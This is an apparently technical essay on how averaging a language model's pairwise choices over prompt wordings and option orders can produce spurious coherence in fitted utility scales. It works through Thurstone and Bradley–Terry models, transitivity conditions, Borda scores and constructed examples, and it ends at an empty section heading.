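# Averaging over prompt framings and orderings as a source of spurious utility coherence

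## How a language model's answers are pooled and turned into one utility scale

To elicit a large language model's preferences, researchers ask it thousands of two-option questions and fit a utility scale to the answers. The scale gives each option a number so that, in each pair, the option with the higher number is the one the model should choose more often. When one scale fits well, researchers call the model's preferences coherent, and some go on to speak of the model's values. But models often change their answers when the wording changes or the two options trade places, so most studies ask each question in several ways and average the answers before fitting the scale. This averaging might produce some of the coherence that the researchers report.

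In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare 50 outcomes while working on different writing tasks. When the task was a school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when the task was a video blog script, and in none when the task was a news article or a Reddit post, or when the model was given a bare question with no task. The researchers could see this difference because they fitted a separate scale to each framing. If they had pooled all the votes, preventing AI self-modification would have had a single rank, which would have been wrong for at least some of the framings.

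Most studies pool only over rephrasings of a question, which is a smaller change than switching the task. In a companion experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant shifts in 22 of 60 comparisons between tasks but only 3 of 30 comparisons between paraphrases. The Claude case is therefore toward the high end of the shifts that pooling might hide in an ordinary study.

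### From one question to a pooled proportion

The basic instrument is the forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of two options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model reads two descriptions of the state of the world, labelled "Option A" and "Option B". The prompt asks which state the model would prefer and tells it to reply with one letter, so it cannot answer "neither" or "it depends".

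Any such question is asked in some context, meaning a particular wording, option order and set of labels. Researchers usually vary all three. They swap the options so that each appears first half the time, replace A and B with other letters, numbers or random identifiers, and reword the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, crossed four wordings with both orders, sampled each combination repeatedly and assigned the identifiers at random. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used three question forms, two orders and ten repeats, which gave 60 answers per moral dilemma from each of 22 models.

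Pooling combines the answers from several contexts into one choice proportion per pair of options. Suppose a study has a model choose between options x and y in two wordings and two orders, ten times per combination. Under the first wording, the model picks x ten times in one order and nine in the other. Under the second, it picks x five times and four times. The total is 28 picks out of 40, a pooled proportion of 0.70. The fit uses this proportion and omits the model's slight lean toward y under the second wording.

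Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote the operation down formally, as a weighted sum:

pooled P(x over y) = Σ w(c) · P(x over y in context c)

where the weights w(c) add up to one. They gave every question form equal weight. They also pointed out that nobody knows the natural distribution of ways to ask a question, that the analyst therefore has to choose one, and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. The example above shows how easily. With equal weights the model prefers x at 0.70. If the first wording counts for a tenth and the second for nine tenths, the proportion is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50, and the preference has gone.

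The same paper measures what the pooled proportion leaves out. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that, for a two-way choice, runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when it is a coin flip. The entropy of a pooled proportion is exactly the sum of the average uncertainty within contexts and the disagreement between them. When the pooled proportion is one half, the 1 bit of entropy is all uncertainty within contexts if the model flips a coin in every context, and all disagreement between contexts if it always picks x under one wording and always picks y under another. The pooled proportion alone does not distinguish these two cases. Scherrer and colleagues reported both parts separately and remarked that models which are confident within each form but inconsistent across forms are hard to interpret.

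### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

Two old statistical models turn a table of proportions into a scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his in 1927. Each option's utility is a normal random variable with a mean μ and a variance σ²; at each question the chooser draws a utility for both options and takes the one with the higher draw. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, so

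P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Let the means be 1.0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations 0.6 and 0.8. The denominator is then √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the model chooses x with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If both standard deviations double, the probability falls to Φ(0.25) = 0.60 although the means have not moved.

The Bradley–Terry model has one score θ per option and no separate variances:

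P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θx − θy))

Under Bradley–Terry, a score gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.69 under Thurstone. The numbers differ because the two scales use different units. A Bradley–Terry fit would reproduce the 0.69 by putting the options 0.81 apart.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, treats both as versions of one idea, in which the choice probability depends only on the difference between two numbers. Her main example uses data from 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. The fitted Thurstone values for London and Paris are 0.982 and 0.561, so the predicted probability that a student picks London over Paris is Φ(0.421) = 0.66. In the raw data, 186 students picked London, 91 picked Paris and 26 had no preference. For this fit, Cattelan gave each university half of the undecided students, so the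 observed share for London is 199 out of 303, also 0.66. Splitting non-answers in half is reasonable for students who said they had no preference, but harder to justify for a model that has not said so.

The variances in Thurstone's model can also be misleading. If an option ranks near the top under one wording and near the bottom under another, the fit can give it a middling mean and a large variance. The language model then appears unsure about the option, even though its answers were consistent within each wording.

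### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Preferences fit on a line only if choices are transitive in some sense, and probabilistic choices can be transitive in several. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same condition, that the model choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent. If a model chooses A over B with proportion 0.60, B over C with 0.70 and A over C with 0.55, its choices satisfy the weak form but not the strong one, because 0.55 is below 0.70. They would satisfy both if the proportion for A over C were 0.78.

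Bradley–Terry choices always satisfy strong transitivity, since the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. So do Thurstone choices when all options share one variance. When each option has its own variance, as in *Utility Engineering*, only weak transitivity is guaranteed. For example, if A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 3, the formula gives probabilities of 0.88 for A over B, 0.57 for B over C and 0.63 for A over C. Strong transitivity would require the last to be at least 0.88. A violation of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against a Bradley–Terry scale, but it does not rule out a Thurstone scale with separate variances.

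Passing the strong condition also does not prove that a single scale exists. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) give a counterexample with four cars in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*. The cars are numbered from most to least comfortable, and their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre; otherwise comfort decides, with some randomness. The buyer can then choose car 1 over car 2 six times in eight and car 3 over car 4 five times in eight. On a single scale, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would therefore be wider than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both would make the gap between 1 and 3 wider than the gap between 2 and 4. But the buyer chooses 1 over 3 seven times in eight and 2 over 4 every time. These choices satisfy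 strong transitivity, yet they cannot be reproduced by giving each car a single number.

People regularly violate strong transitivity. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a paper on human choices between gambles, cites a review that found many such violations but little evidence that people violate weak transitivity. It would be odd to hold language models to the stricter standard alone.

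### The usual signs of coherence

Studies in this area tend to use three measurements. The first is the rate of cycles, which are triples in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered by coin flip would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, and Mazeika and colleagues report rates below 1% for the largest models they tested. The second is decisiveness, the average distance of the proportions from one half. The third is held-out accuracy. The researcher fits the scale to some of the pairs, then measures the share of the remaining pairs in which the model more often chose the option with the higher fitted utility.

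Held-out accuracy needs a winner for every pair, so the researcher first rounds each proportion to 0 or 1. The rounding follows an old convention that a chooser prefers a to b if and only if it picks a with a probability of at least 50%. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, traces this convention to the economists Block and Marschak. Current work often uses held-out accuracy as an entry test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 Thurstone scales and checked that each one exceeded 0.85 on held-out pairs before running its experiments. The threshold is a reasonable check that the fit has worked, but rounding counts 0.51 and 0.99 as the same win, and it turns the 0.70 in the earlier example into a win for x.

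When researchers compute these measurements from pooled proportions, two models with the same pooled table get the same marks, whatever happened inside the contexts.

### Spurious coherence

Spurious coherence occurs when one utility scale fits the pooled answers well, even though no single scale governs the answers within the contexts. Three different kinds of behaviour can produce it.

A language model may rank options consistently within each context but differently across contexts. Pooling its answers blends these rankings, and the blend can still fit one utility scale. Statisticians describe such data with a mixture of rankings, in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, drawn with fixed probabilities. Testing the pooled answers for transitivity does not settle whether they came from such a mixture. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement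 Axioms* notes that choice proportions can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting any mixture of rankings, and vice versa.

A model may also have no consistent ranking within any context. Under one wording it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while under another its answers form a cycle among different options. The answers that create each cycle are then outnumbered by those from other wordings, so the pooled preferences are consistent. These inconsistencies resemble ordinary noise, except that asking again in the same context would produce the same inconsistent answers. One can argue that averaging is meant to remove such quirks. This argument has some force if researchers keep getting the same scale with new wordings, and much less if the scale depends on the particular set they started with.

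Finally, position may decide the answers. A position effect is a tendency to choose the option in a given slot or under a given label, whatever it contains. A model that always picks the first option chooses x every time in one order and never in the other, so the pooled proportion is exactly one half. If that happened for every pair, all utilities would be equal and the fit would be perfect, but the lack of decisiveness would reveal the position effect. It is harder to detect when a model answers by content for options that are far apart in utility and by position for options that are close. The position effect then produces proportions of one half for close options, which is about what a utility scale predicts. Mazeika and colleagues interpret these halves as the model's way of expressing indifference, and if they are right, the coherence is real.

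Pooling can hide only a limited amount of disagreement between contexts. With four equally weighted contexts and a pooled proportion of 0.95, no single context can be below 0.80, because the other three cannot exceed 1. Very lopsided pooled answers therefore indicate agreement across the contexts that the study included. Spurious coherence can arise from pairs with middling proportions, which determine the fine order of the scale and the distances on it.

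### Why researchers pool anyway

Asking in only one order is usually worse than pooling over both. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested models on 1,508 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing a stereotype. A model that always picks the first sentence scores 1.00 for stereotyping when the stereotyped sentence comes first and 0.00 when it comes second. Three Qwen base models swung almost that far. A study that used a single order would have reported either extreme bias or none, depending on the order.

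How common this is in current models depends on the question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of general-knowledge questions through four positions. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy varied between positions by 56.9 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.2 for GPT-5.2, while models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. Knowing the right answer can override a habit of favoring one position, but preference questions give a model less basis for choosing. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four recent models, with reasoning switched off, which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the options reversed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and in 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5.

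A model that picks the first and second options about equally often can still be sensitive to their order, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social judgement, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, but that doesn't show that order had no effect on individual answers. In one study from *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications with the decision model JEV, the average lean toward one slot was only 0.003, yet 8.5% of the answers flipped when the options were swapped. These flips had little effect on the scores computed from JEV's answers, which correlated at 0.982 between the two orders, so averaging them could hardly have produced the scale.

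Averaging over orders removes a model's bias toward one position, but it also pulls win proportions toward one half. This does more harm when position matters more for some options than for others, because the proportions may then shift by different amounts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on whether models favour text written by models. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, against 26% of the others, which pulled the raw win share of its own texts from 0.83 down to 0.63. This looked like a dislike of its own writing, but the difference almost vanished among items where both orders gave the same winner.

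Answers are pooled over several wordings because any one wording is an arbitrary choice among many that would have done as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two older GPT models ten questions in two equivalent wordings, with 20 trials each, and the majority winner changed on two of the ten questions for one model and three for the other. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, ran personality questionnaires on 13 small models and found many items where equivalent rewordings and answer symbols accounted for more than half of the explained variation, and therefore more than the persona the model was supposed to be playing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses five templates per question to keep the quirks of a single phrasing out of the result.

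Sometimes a single wording cannot show whether an answer reflects a model's judgment or a bias toward that answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool would be a wise choice, then reversed the question. Four models mostly answered No both times. They looked cautious about using the tool on the first wording alone, but they were biased toward answering No.

Collecting more questions does not help with any of this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which concerns measurements taken from models' internal activations, found that the ranking of the same models changed with the prompt. It argues that averaging over many prompts can fix such a comparison, but adding test items cannot. The result is a reliable average over a family of prompts, which a model can have without following it under any single prompt in the family.

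## Small worked examples of what a pooled table can hide

Real studies can seldom show whether a model follows its pooled average in any single context, because few collect enough answers per context to fit a scale there. Constructed examples can, because whoever builds one chooses how the model behaves in each context and can then check which measurements detect that behavior. In the five examples here, the model always picks the same option when asked the same question in the same context, whatever order the options appear in. Any uncertainty in the pooled tables therefore comes from the pooling.

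### Two opposite rankings that look like noise

A model ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D in 70% of contexts and in the reverse order in the other 30%. A then beats B in 70% of all answers, and the earlier letter wins equally often in each of the other five pairs.

| Pair | Two opposite rankings, 70:30 | One ranking, 30% errors | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
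| B over C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C over D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| A over C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B over D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A over D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

In three contexts out of ten, the model ranks the options in reverse, from D down to A, yet it still counts as coherent by the usual measurements. The pooled preferences contain no cycle. They satisfy strong transitivity, because A beats C as often as A beats B or B beats C. A scale that runs from A down to D correctly predicts the pooled winner in all six pairs, so its accuracy after rounding is 100%.

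The Bradley–Terry fit misses some proportions by up to 0.10, because it has to make distant options easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. This misfit is not evidence of a second ranking, because a model with the single ranking A, B, C, D that gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, on every pair and in every context, produces the same table and the same misfit. Economists face the same ambiguity when they pool choices from many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that a 60% share for one option can mean that everyone chooses it with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

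A researcher can distinguish the two models by separating the contexts. The model with two opposite rankings always gives the same answer when asked a question again in the same context. The model with one ranking makes errors, so its second answer differs from its first 42% of the time. Within a context, the model with two rankings never produces a cycle, while the error-prone model, asked once about each pair in a triple, produces one 21% of the time. In the entropy split that Scherrer and colleagues used, a pooled proportion of 0.70 carries 0.88 bits of uncertainty, all of it between contexts for the model with two rankings and within contexts for the error-prone model.

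A researcher who fits one Bradley–Terry scale in effect assumes that disagreement between contexts is noise. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make this criticism of leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. Each context in their analysis is a user with a task, and they want to rank the models by average utility over all contexts. One vote per context is not enough, however many contexts there are. The number of repeats needed in each context depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between models. A simple method, which estimates the utilities in each context and averages them, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, while the best methods need on the order of log(1/Δ). Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the repeats by about a hundred for the simple method and by about two for the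 best ones.

Repeated answers are hard to get from people. One release of leaderboard data that Aiyer and Shao cite had fewer than three votes per user. Researchers can ask a language model the same question in the same context as often as they like, so they have less excuse for leaving the issue unresolved when they study models. Some researchers, including Chawla and colleagues, also fit several rankings to a model's answers instead of one.

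### A consistent average of three inconsistent contexts

The next model has no consistent ranking in any context. It compares five options, A to E, in three equally common contexts. In each context it prefers the option earlier in the alphabet, with one exception: C beats A in context 1, D beats B in context 2, and E beats C in context 3.

| Pair | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
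| A over C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B over D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C over E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Each of the other seven pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

In context 1 the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The exceptions in the other two contexts create cycles among B, C and D and among C, D and E. But each exception occurs in only one of the three contexts, so the pooled majority ranks the options in order from A to E, with no cycles, and a scale from A to E again has a rounded accuracy of 100%.

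Strong transitivity does expose the problem. A always beats B and B always beats C, so A should always beat C, but it does so only two times in three. Three of the ten triples fail this way. A violation of strong transitivity can be innocent when each option has its own variance in a Thurstone model, but this one is too large for that. If the draws are independent, such a model always satisfies what Si calls moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent. Here both of those rates are 1.00, while A beats C at a rate of 0.67.

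A mixture of rankings cannot produce this table either. If every ranking puts A above B and B above C, every ranking puts A above C.

The model's preferences contain a cycle in every context, but the pooled scale from A to E is still a good summary of them. It predicts nine out of ten answers in every context, whereas the scale in the previous example got every answer wrong in 30% of contexts. Someone who thinks of wording effects as quirks that averaging should remove could fairly count this model as a success.

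### Condorcet's paradox

Pooling can also make a model look less coherent than it is. Suppose a model sees three equally common contexts and ranks three options in the order A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third.

| Pair | Ranking ABC | Ranking BCA | Ranking CAB | Pooled | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
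| C over A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The pooled majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although the model is consistent in each context. This is Condorcet's paradox, described in 1785 for voters and candidates. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) state that, because of this paradox, someone training one model for many users may find no response that at least half of the users prefer to every alternative. Intransitive pooled answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is confused, and a researcher would have to check the answers within each context before concluding that it is.

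Each option's Borda score, its average probability of being chosen over the others, is 0.50. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same utility, so it represents the cycle as indifference. Its predicted choice probability is off by 0.17 for every pair.

The tie is also fragile. If the contexts have weights of 34%, 33% and 33%, the Borda scores become 0.505 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.495 for C. The pooled majority preferences still form a cycle, but the fit now ranks the options A, B, C because one wording was slightly more common in the prompt set than the others.

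### An option that changes places

In half of the contexts, option X beats both Y and Z. In the other half it loses to both. Y always beats Z.

| Pair | Ranking XYZ | Ranking YZX | Pooled | Bradley–Terry fit | Thurstone, large variance for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| X over Z | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Y over Z | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

A Bradley–Terry scale cannot represent this, because if X is level with both Y and Z, then Y must be level with Z. The fit is a compromise that misses each of the three pairs by 0.18.

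A Thurstone model with separate variances can fit these proportions closely. The last column comes from means of 0 for X, 1 for Y and −1 for Z, with standard deviations of 10 for X and 0.5 for the other two. Because X's draws vary so widely, they land above Y's about as often as below them, and the same is true for Z. Raising X's standard deviation further brings both proportions arbitrarily close to 0.50. The fit in *Utility Engineering* also allows separate variances. The model thus represents disagreement between contexts as uncertainty about X, and it places X's mean in the middle of the scale, a position X does not occupy in any context.

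The large variance can still serve as a warning, as it does in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The paper studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data used to fit the utilities. One of its methods learns a mean and a variance for every option with the same formula as Thurstone's. The paper tests this method on comparisons of chatbot responses, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and leaves the objective out of the fitted model's input. GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data under the opposite objective, because otherwise the subject of each conversation would have revealed the objective.

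To measure the effect, they computed the share of the total variance in utility that came from differences between the options' means. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. Mixing the two objectives clearly moved more of the variation into the fitted variances. But each objective alone also left some there, and researchers with only the combined data would have had no baseline for the 0.53. Because ordinary noise also produces fitted variance, a high fitted variance is a reason to separate the contexts but cannot replace doing so.

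### Two opposite cycles

In the most extreme case, the model has cyclic preferences in each of two equally common contexts. In one, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other, it reverses all three preferences.

| Pair | Context 1 | Context 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C over A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Every pooled proportion is one half, so a scale with three equal utilities fits the table exactly under either Bradley–Terry or Thurstone, even though no scale describes the model's choices in either context.

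Many other models produce this table. One flips a coin for every answer. Another always picks the option listed first, and the researcher averages over both orders. A third ranks the options ABC in half of the contexts and CBA in the rest, and a fourth alternates between BAC and CAB. Siththaranjan and colleagues use pairs of rankings like the last two to show how much a pooled table leaves out. B is always in the middle in the first pair, and A is in the second. A voting rule that gave extra credit for first places would treat the two pairs differently, so it can't be computed from pooled proportions alone. They prove that the Borda count and its rescalings are the only rules awarding points for each place in a ranking that can be.

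Pooling can hide strong preferences in the same way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a population in which a small minority gives one option a utility of 1 and all others 0. The majority gives that option 0 and each of the others a tiny positive utility. Each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, and the group sizes are chosen so that every pooled proportion is one half, which looks like indifference. Yet when choices respond to utility with a strength of 5 on the paper's scale, the minority's favourite can have an average utility about 2.5 times that of any other option. This happens because the curve that turns utilities into probabilities is S-shaped, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference hardly changes the answers. Pooling over contexts instead of people can likewise hide a strong preference for an option under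 one rare wording.

More two-option questions would not separate these cases. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a Thurstone-style model in which the utilities of different options can be correlated. They prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities. If the means are equal, for example, every pairwise probability is one half whatever the correlations are. Asking for the best of three options is enough to identify the means and correlations in their model. It would also separate a coin-flipper, which picks each of three options a third of the time, from a model that alternates between the rankings ABC and CBA, which never picks B.

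A pooled table with 0.50 in every cell would not look coherent, because its decisiveness is zero. The cycles are easier to miss when the three options sit in the middle of a longer list. With ten options, seven in fixed places and three in the opposite cycles, 42 of the 45 pairs are completely decisive and the other three look like ties. A single scale fits this pooled table almost perfectly, even though one of the 120 triples is cyclic within each context. Pooling does hide that cycle, but it misrepresents only the three pairs involved.

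### Why the Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda score

The ties in Condorcet's paradox follow from a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fit to answers pooled over hidden contexts ranks the options exactly by Borda score, so one option gets a higher utility than another if and only if its average probability of being chosen is higher.

The proof starts from the condition that holds wherever the fit is at its best. The fitting procedure looks for the scores θ that make the observed answers most likely. At the best scores, a small change to any one of them brings no improvement, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every option a, this works out as

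Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(θa − θc)) = Σ P(a over c)

where both sums run over all the other options c. On the left is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for a if it meets every other option once. On the right is the number that it wins on average in the data. The two must be equal for every option.

If a has a higher Borda score than b, the fit must also score a above b. Suppose instead that it scored a equal to or below b. The fitted model would then predict that a does no better than b against any third option and has at most an even chance against b itself, so a's total predicted wins could not exceed b's. But predicted wins equal actual wins, and a has more actual wins than b, so this is impossible. The argument also works in reverse, and it still holds under a common adjustment that adds a small penalty for extreme scores to the fit.

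The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the proportions are exact. It also assumes that the researcher samples all pairs equally often and that the fit can give any option any score. Finally, P(a over b) and P(b over a) must sum to one regardless of presentation order, which averaging over both orders guarantees.

The Borda score can disagree with the majority preference between two options, as another example from the same paper shows. Option A has a utility of 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. B has 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the other 10%, where A always has 0. C always has 2. A therefore beats both B and C in 60% of contexts, while B beats C in 90%, which gives B a higher Borda score than A even though A beats B in most contexts.

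| Option | Average utility | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A has the highest average utility and wins both of its comparisons, but the fit ranks B first because B beats C by so much. The fitted probability for A over B is 0.46, when it should be above 0.5.

The order also depends on which pairs the researcher asks about most. If the study asks about A and B more than 1.5 times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fit moves A ahead of B, even though the proportions in the table stay the same. Gölz and colleagues use this sensitivity to prove that uneven sampling can lead to very poor choices. They also note that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard deliberately collects more comparisons for new and highly ranked models. A study that concentrates its questions on close pairs to save money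 similarly departs from the theorem's assumptions.

### Some order always comes out

We can compute Borda scores from any table of proportions and sort them into a ranking. With the penalty for extreme scores, the fit also has exactly one solution for any table. A plausible ranking of outcomes from best to worst is therefore no evidence that the model has a utility scale. Cyclic answers and coin flips also produce a ranking, apart from exact ties, which are rare in finite data.

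A ranking can place one option above another even when the two are identical. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard. One copy finished several places above the other by luck, because the number of votes was limited and the leading models were close together.

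How well the fitted scale reproduces the proportions can count as evidence. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why the scores themselves cannot. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry table closest to the true one, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often in the data. They then built two artificial sets of preferences with the same closest table, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the same target in both cases, and if anything slightly closer for the preferences that broke the model. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model held and 6.6 where it did not.

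Under the condition from the Borda proof, each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, so the gaps between observed and fitted proportions cancel out for each option. With three options, this happens only when the gaps are the same size and run in one direction around the triangle, so cyclic preferences show up in these gaps and not in the scores. The gap was 0.17 in Condorcet's paradox and 0.14 in the example where B overtook A.

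Rounding the proportions before checking the fit discards most of the evidence of misfit. For the model with five options and a different cycle in each context, rounded accuracy was 100%, even though the Bradley–Terry fit gives B over C a probability of 0.69 and B beats C every time. That gap of 0.31 is easy to detect, but the gaps of up to 0.10 for the two opposite rankings are harder, because a proportion based on 40 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. To distinguish a gap of that size from chance, a study needs many more answers per pair or a test that combines all the pairs.

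A close fit to unrounded proportions is still evidence only about the pooled table. The opposite cycles fit perfectly.

### Contexts that move several options together

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling over hidden contexts can leave the order of options intact. If each context shifts every option's utility independently, and the shifts have the same distribution for all options, the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average utilities. Many ordinary kinds of noise meet this condition. This supports averaging over trivial changes in wording, which probably shift individual answers more or less at random.

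Other changes in context are unlikely to work that way. A prompt that dwells on loss of life would presumably affect every outcome that involves deaths. If a context shifts all options by the same amount, no comparison changes. If it shifts only a group of them, the shifts are not independent, and the Thurstone formula that assumes independence gives the wrong answer. Take two options with means of 1.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1. With independent draws, the first beats the second with probability 0.64. If most of the variation comes from a shared shift, giving a correlation of 0.9, the probability is 0.87, because the shared shift cancels out when the two are compared.

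A fit that assumes independence can also assign the variance to the wrong option. In the example where X changes places, the contexts ranked the options XYZ and YZX. X may have fallen from the top to the bottom, or Y and Z may have risen past it together. The pooled table is the same in both cases, so the fit always assigns the large variance to X.

A large variance for X can no longer explain the table if a fourth option, W, always ranks just below X. The two rankings are then XWYZ and YZXW. X always beats W, Y always beats Z, and the four pairs that cross between the groups stand at 0.50. The large variance would bring X's comparisons with Y and Z to one half, but it would do the same to its comparison with W. If an independent Thurstone fit gives both X over W and Y over Z a probability of at least 0.98, it must put at least one of the crossing pairs above 0.92. A model with correlated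 utilities could nearly reproduce the whole table, but by the theorem of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, pairwise proportions alone would not determine its correlations. To learn which options rise and fall together, a researcher has to keep the data from each context separate or ask about three options at a time.

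## Swapping the two options: order averaging in the 2025 Utility Engineering study

The simplest way to vary the context of a question is to swap its two options, and this is the only variation Mazeika and colleagues average over in their main experiments. Their prompt has a single wording and a single pair of labels, "A" and "B", so their utility scales cannot be blends of rankings from different wordings. If averaging created any of the coherence they report, it did so by cancelling out answers that depend on the order of the options.

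### The design and the main results

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In some, the model receives something, such as a kayak, $10 or a job as a fry cook. Others describe events, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. They asked 23 models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary, to choose between pairs of these outcomes. Each model answered each selected question ten times in each order, so each pooled proportion is based on 20 answers.

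Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Asking about all of them would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers asked about 8,965. They began with random pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted a first Thurstone model. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, favouring outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far, and refitted the model after each batch. The final fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They tested it on other pairs drawn at random.

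The fit is therefore based mostly on close pairs, where an option's position in the prompt most easily decides the answer. Two outcomes drawn at random from a ranking of 500 are 167 places apart on average, so most of the held-out pairs used for testing are distant. High held-out accuracy is good evidence for the broad order of the scale but weaker evidence for the order of neighbours.

Accuracy rose with model capability, measured by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. More capable models were also more decisive, and their answers contained fewer cycles, with a reported rate below 1% for the largest models. The NeurIPS 2025 conference version keeps these results and adds a comparison with answers simulated by coin flip.

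| | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Probability of a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

The paper gives the cycle figures as logarithms, and the converted values fit poorly with the rest of the paper. GPT-4o's rate is above 1%, and coin flips should produce a cycle in 25% of triples, not 33%. The measure may not be a simple count of cyclic triples.

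The comparison rules out random answering as the source of the good fit, but not position effects, because a coin flipper's answers don't depend on the order of the options. A model that always answered "A" would have an average confidence of exactly 50%, which is lower than the coin flipper's because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly.

GPT-4o's confidence of 90.3% limits how much position can explain. If position completely decides some pairs, giving them a confidence of 50%, and the model's answers are unanimous on all the others, the first group can make up at most 19% of the pairs. Most of GPT-4o's scale is therefore based on answers that stay the same when the options are swapped, and only the meaning of the other answers is in doubt.

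### Position answers as a sign of indifference

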